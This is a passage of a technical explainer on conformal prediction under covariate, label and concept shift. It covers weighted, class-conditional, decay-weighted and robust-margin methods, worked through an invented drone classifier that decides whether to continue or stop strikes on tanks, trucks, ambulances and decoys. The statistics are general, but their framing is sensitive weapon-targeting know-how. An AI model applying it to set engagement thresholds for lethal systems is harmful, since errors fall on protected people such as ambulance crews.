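# Conformal prediction for changing battlefield data: weighted, adaptive and online methods

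## Prediction sets and the assumption that field data look like test data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. An ordinary image classifier returns one guess, such as "tank", while the same classifier with conformal prediction returns a prediction set, such as {tank, decoy}. A larger set means a less certain identification. Coverage means that the set contains the true label, or the rate at which it does, and a set without the true label is a miss. The user sets the acceptable miss rate, called the miscoverage level α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90% coverage. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the framework in the 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives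 worked examples ranging from tumour images to weather forecasts.

The method makes no assumption about how the model works, but it does assume that the cases it is used on resemble the cases used to set it up. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this by its usual name, the "closed-world assumption", and notes that developers of autonomous systems often make it. The assumption is unlikely to hold in war, because seasons change, units rotate, and an enemy who learns what a classifier responds to can change his vehicles on purpose. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian firms favour small recognition models partly because they can retrain them quickly as battlefield conditions change. The Institute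 for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that still depend on people to modify and train the model for new surroundings.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, divides the labelled data into two parts, one to train the model and the other to set a threshold.

In an invented example, a drone carries a classifier that sorts vehicles into four classes: tank, truck, ambulance and decoy. For each image it outputs four numbers that add up to 1, called softmax outputs. Nobody has checked whether these numbers behave like probabilities. The user sets α = 0.1. If the prediction set contains only tank or only truck, the engagement continues. A set with several labels goes to a human operator, and any set that includes ambulance stops the engagement, because ambulances are protected under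 the law of war.

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Finish training and freeze the model.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a candidate label fits the image badly. The standard choice for a classifier is 1 minus the softmax output for that label.
3. Gather a calibration set of n labelled images that played no part in training, and compute the score of the true label for each.
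4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. For a new image, score all the candidate labels and keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the developers have 19 calibration images, far fewer than they would want for a real system but few enough to list the scores here. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.19, 0.23, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.54, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.88. Here k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.72. The prediction set therefore includes every label whose softmax output is at least 0.28.

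Now an image arrives with outputs of 0.51 for tank, 0.36 for decoy, 0.09 for truck and 0.04 for ambulance. The corresponding scores are 0.49, 0.64, 0.91 and 0.96. Only tank and decoy fall under 0.72, so the set is {tank, decoy} and the image goes to the operator. For a different vehicle the outputs are truck 0.61, ambulance 0.30, decoy 0.06 and tank 0.03. The single best guess would have been "truck". The prediction set is {truck, ambulance}, and the engagement stops. (A set can also come out empty, if all four outputs are nearly equal and none reaches 0.28. The rule above has no line for that case, and it should: an empty set belongs with the operator too.)

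The calibration images must be ones the model was not trained on, because a model usually fits its training images too well. Scores computed on training images would be too small, and so would the threshold. A threshold also applies only to the model version used to compute it, so a team that retrains its classifier every few weeks has to score its calibration images again each time, leaving out any used in the retraining.

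### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new image's true label, which is still unknown. Because the model is frozen, exchangeable examples give exchangeable scores. Every ordering of the n+1 scores is then equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n+1, leaving ties aside.

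The prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which means that Sₙ₊₁ ranks k or lower among the n+1 scores. This has probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. With 19 calibration images, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives this argument as a short lemma and adds that, if no scores are tied, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1). The method then does not reach its target by being far too cautious.

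Conformal prediction controls how often the sets miss the true label, however poor the model is, but only a good model can make the sets small. Suppose a broken classifier outputs 0.25 for each of four classes on every image. All calibration scores equal 0.75, so the threshold is 0.75 and each prediction set contains all four labels. The sets always include the true label, but the drone never engages anything. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point with scores that are pure noise, which produce sets that still cover at the promised rate but are useless.

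How useful a figure like 90% is to someone in the field depends on what the guarantee averages over and what someone must observe for it to hold. Ordinary split conformal prediction averages over nearly everything and requires a labelled calibration set from the same source as the field data. The methods for handling changing data each differ on both points.

### What the 90% averages over

The probability in the proof is taken over all the randomness at once, including which images landed in the calibration set, which vehicle appears next, and in what light. Statisticians call this marginal coverage.

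The guarantee averages over, among other things, the random draw of calibration images. Once the developers have fixed the threshold, the classifier's actual coverage may be above or below 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that for independent draws without ties this coverage follows a Beta distribution, with mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2) when (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number. For the 19 images above, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in twelve leaves the drone with true coverage below 80%. With 499 images, the standard deviation drops to about 1.3 points. A unit that flies with one threshold for months depends on a single draw from that distribution, so the size of the calibration set matters even though the theorem holds for any n.

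A more dangerous average is the one over classes. Suppose the drone's threshold, now set with plenty of data, performs like this on 1,000 vehicles drawn from the same source:

| True class | Vehicles | True label in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| Truck | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| Decoy | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Ambulance | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The marginal coverage guarantee holds even though 25 ambulances, half the total, get a set without the label "ambulance". Not all of these misses lead to a strike, because a set like {truck, decoy} still goes to the operator. But marginal coverage does not limit how many of the 25 get the set {truck}.

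This pattern is well documented, although the numbers above are invented. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) point out in *Predicted Class Correction* that marginal coverage is an average of the class coverages weighted by how common each class is, so frequent classes dominate the shared threshold and hard or rare ones tend to be under-covered. In their tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the worst class among those without calibration data had coverage of 65.8%. In a medical example closer to the ambulance case, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the overall guarantee held on a set of skin images, but melanoma was under-covered and the common harmless mole was over-covered.

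The stronger property is class-conditional coverage, which requires at least 90% coverage within each class, such as among true tanks and among true ambulances. The method sorts the calibration scores of each class separately, takes a threshold from each list, and includes a label in the set when its score is no higher than its own class's threshold. The rank argument then applies within each class. In the example, the ambulance threshold might rise from 0.72 to 0.95, which would admit the label at an output of only 0.05. More ambulances would then get the right label, but more ordinary trucks would get the set {truck, ambulance}, which stops an engagement. Most users should accept that trade for a protected class, though commanders will notice the additional stopped engagements.

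The recipe needs labelled examples of rare classes. At α = 0.1 a class needs at least nine calibration images, because with eight the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. The usual convention, which *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) also follows, is to give such a class an infinite threshold, so its label enters every set. If the developers have photographs of only eight enemy ambulances, every set contains "ambulance" and the drone never fires, which is safe, but a procurement office would reject it. Nine images are barely better, because the threshold is then the largest of the nine scores and there is about a 13% chance that true coverage on ambulances is below 80%.

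Researchers have proposed ways to set thresholds for classes with little or no calibration data. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) proposes grouping classes whose scores behave alike and giving each group one threshold. Octadion and colleagues predict a threshold for a class with no calibration examples from the class's position in the classifier's final layer. For the ImageNet class just mentioned, this raised coverage from 65.8% to 75.0%, compared with 80.3% for an idealised correction that used the test labels. The method still guarantees only marginal coverage on the classes that have calibration data. In the same study, even the idealised correction showed no measurable improvement in the worst class when there were fewer than about 35 test examples per class, so an acceptance test with a dozen ambulances can provide very little evidence about coverage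 for ambulances.

No method can usefully guarantee a 90% chance of including the correct label for a particular image without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when inputs vary continuously, as images in effect do, a method with such a guarantee can do essentially no better than a trivial one that returns every label 90% of the time and no label otherwise. An operator would be wrong to read "90%" as the chance that the set on the screen contains the correct label.

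### Exchangeability and how the field breaks it

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the textbook one of independent draws from one distribution. For instance, photographs drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pile are exchangeable but not independent. This helps to explain why laboratory tests of conformal prediction so rarely fail. A developer who shuffles one archive of images and splits it into calibration and test halves makes the images exchangeable by shuffling them. An image from next month's flight was not in that archive, so the shuffling does not make it exchangeable with the calibration images.

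The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. If the calibration set consists of 2,000 video frames from ten flights, frames from the same flight are very similar, and a frame from an eleventh flight is not a random member of the collection. The effective sample size is closer to ten than to 2,000. In war, however, the most important failures come from a change in the source of the data, and statisticians classify these by what changes and what stays the same.

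In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label given an input does not. The first snow of winter can cause such a shift on the battlefield. Suppose one calibration image in ten shows snow, and the shared threshold covers 92% of vehicles on bare ground and 72% on snow, which makes 90% overall. When nine images in ten show snow, coverage falls to 74%, although the classifier, the threshold and the vehicles are the same. Hodge and colleagues list other causes of this kind of shift: a model trained by day and flown at night, more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, a camera that blurs, and a mounting that wears and vibrates. Tibshirani and colleagues produced the effect by resampling measurements of aerofoil noise to favour some inputs over others, which lowered average coverage from about 90% to 82.2%. Covariate shift is visible in the images, so someone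 can spot the snow by comparing this week's pictures with the calibration set, without knowing what any of the vehicles were.

Label shift is a change in the mix of true classes while each class looks the same as before. Suppose the enemy breaks off an offensive and starts evacuating its wounded, so that 1,000 vehicles now include 300 tanks, 350 trucks, 150 decoys and 200 ambulances. Applying the class coverages in the table gives 279 + 322 + 135 + 100 = 836 covered vehicles, or 83.6%, six points lower than before. The number of ambulances whose prediction set omits the label "ambulance" rises from 25 to 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that class-conditional thresholds fix this completely, because if every class has at least 90% coverage, so does any mixture of them. These thresholds do not help with the snow, which changes what each class looks like.

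Under concept shift, the probability of each label for a given input changes. Suppose a classifier returns {tank} for 100 images that all look plainly like tanks. In the calibration data, 95 of every 100 such images showed real tanks and five showed unusually good decoys. The enemy then withdraws most of its tanks and replaces them with inflatable copies that look the same on the drone's camera, so that 60 of the 100 images now show decoys. The classifier still returns {tank} each time, so coverage on these images falls from 95% to 40%. Because the images look the same as before, the drop can be detected only by finding out what the objects really were.

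Label shift also changes what an ambiguous image probably shows, because it changes the class mix. If tanks and trucks produce a certain blurred outline equally often, that outline is a truck half the time when the two are equally common, and four times in five when trucks outnumber tanks by four to one. Under label shift, knowing the new mix is enough to work out all such changes. The inflatable tanks are different because they no longer look like the decoys in the calibration set, so counting decoys would not correct the threshold.

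Real changes seldom fit these definitions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate shift and label shift as the most popular assumptions, attractive partly because they are easy to compute with, and reports the criticism that either one alone is too narrow for common problems. Snow, for example, whitens the pictures, which is covariate shift, but it also changes which vehicles stand in the open. If the enemy moves his trucks under cover and leaves his decoys outside, a white outline that was usually a truck last winter will usually be a decoy this winter. A user who treats the winter images as a pure covariate shift is assuming that this has not happened, and cannot check that assumption from the images.

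## Weighted conformal prediction when only the inputs change

If snow changes only the mix of images, last winter's labelled snow images are still good evidence about this winter. The calibration set simply holds too few of them. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed the natural correction in 2019: each calibration image counts in proportion to how much more common images like it have become. The weight of an image x is a likelihood ratio,

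w(x) = (density of x among field images) / (density of x among calibration images).

Suppose one image in five showed snow when the developers built the calibration set, and one in two shows snow now. If nothing else about the images has changed, a snow image has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a bare-ground image has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The method divides every weight by their total, so weights of 4 and 1 would give the same result.

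### The weighted threshold

The developers train the model and compute the calibration scores exactly as before. When a new image x arrives, the method turns the weights into shares that add up to 1:

- each calibration image i gets the share w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x));
- the new image gets the share w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The method assigns each calibration image's share to that image's score. The new image's true score is unknown, so its share goes to infinity, the most cautious guess. The threshold is the smallest score at which the running total of shares reaches 1−α. With equal weights, every share is 1/(n+1), which gives the ordinary threshold.

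For example, nine calibration images have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a new image shows snow. The calibration images that scored 0.7 and 0.9 also show snow. Each snow image has a weight of 4 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the total weight, including the new image, is 7 + 8 + 4 = 19.

| Score | Snow | Weight | Running total, unweighted | Running total, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
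| 0.1 to 0.6 (six images) | no | 1 each | 6/10 | 6/19 = 32% |
| 0.7 | yes | 4 | 7/10 | 10/19 = 53% |
| 0.8 | no | 1 | 8/10 | 11/19 = 58% |
| 0.9 | yes | 4 | 9/10 | 15/19 = 79% |
| Infinity (new image) | yes | 4 | 10/10 | 19/19 = 100% |

At α = 0.25, the running total has to reach 75%. It does so at a score of 0.8 without weights and 0.9 with them, so the softmax output a label needs to enter the set falls from 0.2 to 0.1. At α = 0.2, the total has to reach 80%. The nine calibration scores carry only 78.9% of the weight, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains all four labels. The engagement stops because "ambulance" is among them.

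The threshold now depends on the image being classified. A bare-ground image from the same day has weight 1, which makes the total 16, and the running total reaches 15/16 at a score of 0.9. Its threshold at α = 0.2 is therefore 0.9, while the snow image gets every label. The threshold is finite only if the new image's share of the total weight is no larger than α. At α = 0.1, the calibration images together must have at least nine times the new image's weight. With equal weights, this is the familiar minimum of nine images.

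### Why the weights restore coverage

The coverage theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues assumes that the calibration examples are drawn independently from one distribution, that the probability of each label given an image is the same in the field as in calibration, and that every kind of field image could also have appeared in calibration. Under these assumptions, if the user knows the weight function w up to a constant factor, the weighted set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α.

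The proof differs from the ordinary one in one step. Both start with the nine calibration images and the new field image shuffled together, so that we can't tell which is which. If the ten are exchangeable, each has a 1/10 chance of being the field image. After the shift, each snow image is four times as likely as each bare-ground image to be the field image. There are three snow images and seven bare-ground images, so the chance is 4/19 for each snow image and 1/19 for each of the others. Tibshirani and colleagues call such data weighted exchangeable. Formally, the joint density is a product of one weight function per example and a factor that doesn't depend on their order.

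The score of the field image's true label is thus a draw from the ten scores with those chances, and it falls at or below their weighted quantile with probability at least 1−α. Replacing the unknown score with infinity preserves this guarantee. If the true score lies above the quantile, raising it further doesn't change the quantile, so the same labels pass.

The guarantee is still marginal, but coverage is now averaged over the winter mix. If bare-ground and snow images are equally common, a threshold that covers 94% of the former and 86% of the latter meets a 90% target, and coverage for ambulances can be lower than both figures. The weighted method also loses the ordinary method's limit on how far coverage can exceed the target, because one image with a large weight can make up much of the total, as when the threshold above jumped from 0.9 to infinity.

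*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out another condition of the standard theorem, that the field distribution is fixed in advance and independent of the calibration draw. If an enemy learns which vehicles the drone tends to attack and rearranges what he shows it, the field distribution then depends on the calibration set.

### The cost in effective sample size

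Weighting discards information, because a few heavily weighted images account for most of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for how much remains is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the calibration weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example this is 15²/(7 × 1 + 2 × 16) = 225/39, or about 5.8, so the nine images provide roughly as much information as six equally weighted ones.

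A stronger shift reduces the effective sample size much more. If the share of images with snow rises from 10% to 90%, each snow image weighs 81 times as much as a bare-ground one. A calibration set of 1,000 images, 100 of them with snow, then has an effective sample size of about 123. By the formula for ordinary calibration sets, the coverage of the deployed threshold has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, up from 0.9.

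Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of aerofoil noise. They predicted the sound level from five inputs, including frequency and angle of attack, with intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They created a shift by resampling the test half to make low frequencies and high values of one other input more common. Because they designed the shift, they knew the true weights.

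| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true | 90.8% |
| Shifted | estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The true weights restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without a shift. When the researchers ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, with the calibration set cut to the effective sample size, coverage varied by nearly the same amount, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation. Estimated weights added only a little more variation.

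Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, found that in large samples this spread depends on the average squared weight over the calibration distribution. If that average is finite, the error in the deployed threshold's coverage shrinks with the square root of the calibration size, however large the weights can get. If it is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. In one of the paper's cases, halving the error takes eight times as many images instead of four.

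When a condition is as easy to identify as snow, a developer with several hundred labelled snow images could skip the weights and calibrate snow and bare ground separately. Each group would have its own guarantee, whatever the mix of snow and bare ground. Weighting is more useful when conditions vary by degree, as haze, range and light do, and the data has no obvious groups.

### Estimating weights from unlabelled field images

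Developers don't know w(x) in practice, but they can estimate it without labels. They pool the old calibration images with new field images, mark each as "old" or "new", and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If this classifier gives an image a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1−p). An image with p = 0.5 gets weight 1, and one with p = 0.8 gets weight 4. This method is attractive because drones bring back thousands of unlabelled images.

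The theorem no longer holds exactly when the weights are estimated. Lei and Candès bounded the loss of coverage by the average absolute error of the weights, taken over the calibration distribution. Suppose snow has gone from 20% to 50% of images, but the classifier's weights correspond to a rise to only 30%. The average error is then 0.4, so the bound allows a loss of 40 points. This is of little use as a guarantee, and the real loss would usually be much smaller. For example, if the chosen threshold covers 96% of bare-ground images and 76% of snow images, coverage is 90% in the estimated mix and 86% in the real one, a realistic shortfall of four points.

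The aerofoil data were an easy case, with five inputs and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even there, the random forest sometimes gave a point a probability of 1 of being new, which would have made the point's weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 0.99. An image has many thousands of pixels, and a good classifier can often use them to separate old images from new ones almost perfectly. The weights then become extreme and very sensitive to small errors in the estimated probability p, since p = 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and p = 0.999 gives 999. If one of 1,000 calibration images has weight 999 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

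Results on images are mixed. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, used microscope pictures of cells from 14 laboratory experiments, treating each experiment in turn as the new field. Coverage missed the 90% target by an average of 5.36 percentage points with ordinary conformal prediction, 4.03 with weighted conformal prediction and 1.56 with their method. Their method fits a threshold that varies with the image, without estimating a weight for each image, and adds a penalty that steers the fit towards the target coverage in the field. The penalty needs only averages over old and new images, which are much easier to estimate than the full likelihood ratio.

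Photographs from wildlife cameras resemble the drone's problem more closely, because each new site has its own background, light and camera. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) calibrated on 20 sites and tested on 20 others, repeating this 30 times with a coverage target of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on average. Weighted prediction, Joshi and colleagues' method and Wang and Goel's own method all came close to the target on average, and Wang and Goel's varied least between runs. Their method caps the weights while learning them, then raises the coverage target to make up for what the cap removes.

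A ceiling on the weights limits how far one rare calibration image can move the threshold. Suppose 5% of field images show a new kind of smoke that appears in only one calibration image in 10,000. The true weight of a smoke image is then about 500. About one in ten calibration sets of 1,000 images will contain a smoke image, which will hold a third of the total weight. If that image has a low score, the threshold drops and covers only about 85% of ordinary images. With a ceiling of 10, the smoke image has almost no influence, but the target rises from 90% to about 95% to account for the 4.9% field share that the ceiling removes. The choice of ceiling is delicate, and in the wildlife test ceilings of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage.

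Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) avoid the old-or-new classifier in *KMM-CP* by choosing bounded weights that make the average features of the weighted calibration set match those of the field data. They worked with molecules instead of images and measured the average gap between actual and intended coverage over targets from 50% to 90%. On a set of candidate HIV drugs, the gap was 18.5 points without weights. Weights from a logistic classifier increased it to 29.7, while matching features reduced it to 8.7. A selective version, which also declined to predict for the half of the molecules with the least support in the calibration data, reduced it to 1.3. A drone could similarly pass unfamiliar images to its operator, although most images might be unfamiliar in a new theatre.

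Meghrazi and Li (2026) report the most discouraging figures in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*. They took small photographs in ten classes, corrupted by noise, blur, fog, low contrast or compression, and estimated weights from the classifier's sorted scores, only ten numbers per image. Prediction sets averaging at most two labels stayed within their stated miss rate in one of 12 settings with one network and in four of nine with another. Those were the easier settings, in which clean and corrupted images still overlapped. On a data set of dried beans, where the true weights were available, the same method exceeded its stated miss rate by at most 0.2 points, so the failures on photographs came from errors in the estimated weights, not from a flaw in the theorem.

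Meghrazi and Li also found that improving the old-or-new classifier can worsen the estimate of how often the prediction set misses. Their main method fixes the size of the set, and the estimate depends only on the share of the total weight that falls on calibration examples the set missed. In one of the bean tests, recalibrating the classifier made the weights more accurate on average but the estimated miss rate less accurate. A developer therefore cannot judge the weights by the classifier's performance, and Meghrazi and Li say that no check yet exists for when to trust the weights.

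These tests suggest that estimated weights often work better than no weights on images, but that coverage normally still misses its target by several percentage points, so a 90% target is not guaranteed.

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a shortcut that a military user should probably try first. If the whole shift comes from a change in some simple recorded variable, and images taken at the same value of that variable look as they did before, the ratio for that variable alone gives the correct weight. A drone's log already includes altitude, time of day and perhaps snow cover. The worked example used this shortcut when it gave every snow image the same weight.

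### When the mix of classes changes instead

The same construction handles label shift if the weights depend on the class. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, define w(y) as the share of class y in the field divided by its share in the calibration data. If the enemy ends its offensive and ambulances rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000 vehicles, an ambulance image gets a weight of 4. Tank images get 0.75, truck images 0.875 and decoy images 1.

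The new vehicle's class is unknown, so its weight is unknown too. The method therefore tries each label in turn and places that label's weight at infinity, so each label has a slightly different threshold. With the true weights, marginal coverage is again at least 1−α.

Podkopaev and Ramdas expect label shift to be the easier problem because four numbers are much easier to estimate than a function of an image. One standard method needs only the classifier's record of errors and its predictions in the field. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of true ambulances and 2% of other vehicles as ambulances, and this week it labels 13.6% of all vehicles as ambulances. If q is the true share of ambulances, then 0.6q + 0.02(1−q) = 0.136, so q = 0.2. Dividing by the calibration share of 0.05 gives the weight of 4. The calculation fails if the classifier can hardly tell the classes apart, and it gives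 the wrong weight if snow has changed those 60% and 2% rates.

In tests on wine-quality data, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that coverage closely matched the target with true weights and fell slightly below it with estimated weights. Similarly, in *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026), weights from three estimators restored coverage to the target level. Lee, Kim and colleagues report in *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (2026) that every method they compared lost some coverage under stronger shifts, because the weights came from the model's own predictions.

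The class-by-class thresholds described earlier need no weights, and Podkopaev and Ramdas regard the two approaches as complementary. For the drone, it seems fairly clear that a protected class should have its own threshold whenever there are enough images to set one, because reweighting restores only the average coverage over all vehicles.

### Testing the premises on the drone

If the unit replaces its daylight camera with a thermal one, no calibration image resembles a thermal frame, so the likelihood ratio has a zero in its denominator and the theorem does not apply. The old-or-new classifier separates the two sets perfectly. If the developers keep its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, each of a thousand calibration images has a weight of about 0.01, for a total of about 10, while the new frame has a weight of 99. The new frame therefore has 91% of the total weight, which makes the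 threshold infinite and stops every engagement, leaving the drone useless but harmless.

The same change of camera becomes dangerous if the software leaves out the new image's share and computes the threshold from the calibration images alone. Wang and Goel use this common simplification, as do Laghuvarapu and colleagues. Pournaderi shows that it makes little difference in large samples as long as the average squared weight is finite. That condition fails for the thermal camera. The thousand calibration images all have the same tiny weight, so the weights cancel and the software returns the old threshold for the daylight camera, still labelled 90%. Unlike a plain weighted quantile, Wang and Goel's correction should catch this, because their estimate of the missing field share would be close to 1. The selective method of Laghuvarapu and colleagues should catch it too.

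Accurate weights are hard to obtain even when the old and new images overlap. A new video encoder might leave faint traces in every frame that are unrelated to what a tank looks like. The old-or-new classifier would use those traces to separate the images, and the effective sample size would collapse even though the original threshold was still valid. The unlabelled images must also come from the situations in which the drone will make its decisions. If units recover footage mainly from drones that met no jamming or air defence, the weights will reflect conditions in the quieter sectors. Where someone can label new images, recalibrating on them may be simpler. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new source restored coverage without any weights.

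The last premise is that an image of a given appearance still has the same chance of being a truck. This fails for the white outlines mentioned earlier, which were mostly trucks last winter and are mostly decoys now. If the trucks' share of them drops from 80% to 20% and the classifier returns {truck} every time, coverage on these images also drops from 80% to 20%. The weights do not correct for this, because they depend only on what the images look like. They also quadruple the influence of last winter's snow images, whose labels are now the most misleading in the calibration set. Weighting images by their age would at least discount those labels, but more unlabelled footage would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that no rule without field labels can find the right threshold for every class under unrestricted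 shift.

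## When the link between appearance and identity also changes

When the identity behind an appearance changes, as with the white outlines in the snow, a developer can rely less on old labels, leave a margin for a worst case, or get new labels from the field. New labels take the most effort to get, but only they don't depend on a guess about how much has changed.

### Weights that favour recent labels

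In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and give the new image a weight of 1. The threshold comes from a running total of shares, as with likelihood-ratio weights. If the data may change over time, a natural choice is to shrink the weights with age by a factor ρ just below 1, so the latest labelled example has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on.

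These weights depend on an example's age, so nobody has to estimate how common such images have become. In exchange, the guarantee has an error term:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ),

where sᵢ is example i's share of the total weight and dᵢ is a total-variation distance. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If decoys rise from 5% to 30% of vehicles and every other class shrinks, the distance between the two class mixes is 0.25.

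In the bound, dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the whole list of scores, including the new image's, and its distribution after example i and the new image are swapped. If no swap changed the distribution, the new score would behave like a draw from the list with probabilities equal to the shares, and the weighted threshold would cover it at the target rate. Each dᵢ limits how far one swap can move coverage from that rate. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions that produced example i and the new image.

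Suppose the enemy changes his decoys overnight, and the unit has labelled k examples since. Only examples from before the change add to the coverage loss. Each adds at most its share of the weight, however drastic the change, and those shares sum to at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, the loss is at most 37 percentage points after 100 new labels and 5 after 300, so a unit with a 90% target can count on only 53% and 85% coverage respectively.

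A smaller ρ shortens the wait but leaves less data behind the threshold. With a long record of labels, the trade-off looks like this:

| Decay factor ρ | New labels until the loss is at most 5 points | Effective sample size | Approximate standard deviation of coverage at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 39 | 4.7 points |
| 0.99 | 299 | 199 | 2.1 points |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 1,999 | 0.7 points |

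At ρ = 0.9, the new image alone has slightly more than a tenth of the total weight, so at α = 0.1 the threshold is infinite no matter how many labels the unit has.

The inflatable tanks from the earlier example show the effect of the weights. Suppose 40% of all images look plainly like tanks, and the proportion of these that show decoys rises from 5% to 60%, so that decoys of this kind go from 2% to 24% of all images. The classifier gives such images an output of only 0.02 for "decoy", so each of these decoys has a score of 0.98, and every other image scores lower. If the developers start with 1,000 old calibration images and weight everything equally, the threshold reaches 0.98 only after about 565 new labelled images. With ρ = 0.99, it takes about 39. From then on, the tank-like images get the set {tank, decoy} and go to the operator. Many other sets grow as well, because any label with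 an output of at least 0.02 is now included.

For this change, the bound is tighter than the general one. The distribution has moved by 0.24 − 0.02 = 0.22, and a slightly sharper form of the rule for independent examples gives a loss of at most 14 points after 100 labels, instead of 37. But that calculation used the number of decoys among the tank-like images, which the unit doesn't know. Nobody can measure these distances in the field, because they depend on the true identities of vehicles the drone has yet to meet. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge is enough to choose sensible weights. For instance, if the distribution drifts by at most 0.0002 with each example, weights with ρ = 0.99 lose at most four points, though that limit is only as reliable as the assumed drift rate.

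The method has two advantages over weighting by appearance. First, if nothing has changed, every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds, so using the method as a precaution doesn't reduce the guaranteed coverage. Second, the distances depend only on the scores, so a new video encoder that leaves traces in every frame but doesn't affect the classifier's outputs adds nothing to the loss of coverage.

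Barber and colleagues tested weights with ρ = 0.99 on 2,000 simulated examples in which the underlying relationship changed abruptly after the 500th and 1,500th examples. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 83.5% coverage, with steep drops after each change, and the weighted version averaged 88.4%. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers also refitted the prediction model with more weight on recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were about 7% narrower than with ordinary conformal prediction. A unit with fresh labels should probably use some of them for retraining. In all these tests, the true value of each example was available before the next prediction, which is seldom possible for a weapon.

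### Margins for a stated worst case

A developer with no fresh labels can choose how large a change to guard against and raise the threshold enough to cover it. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi, 2024) shows how to calculate this margin, and *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies such margins to robots and aircraft. The user sets a limit ε on the f-divergence between field and calibration data. An f-divergence takes the likelihood ratio between the two distributions, applies a convex function f that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the result over the calibration data. The choice of f determines how heavily large ratios are penalised, and f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the total-variation distance.

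For total variation, the general method simply raises the coverage target from 1−α to 1−α+ε. The threshold is then the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α+ε)⌉. A change of size ε can lower coverage by at most ε, so coverage remains at least 1−α.

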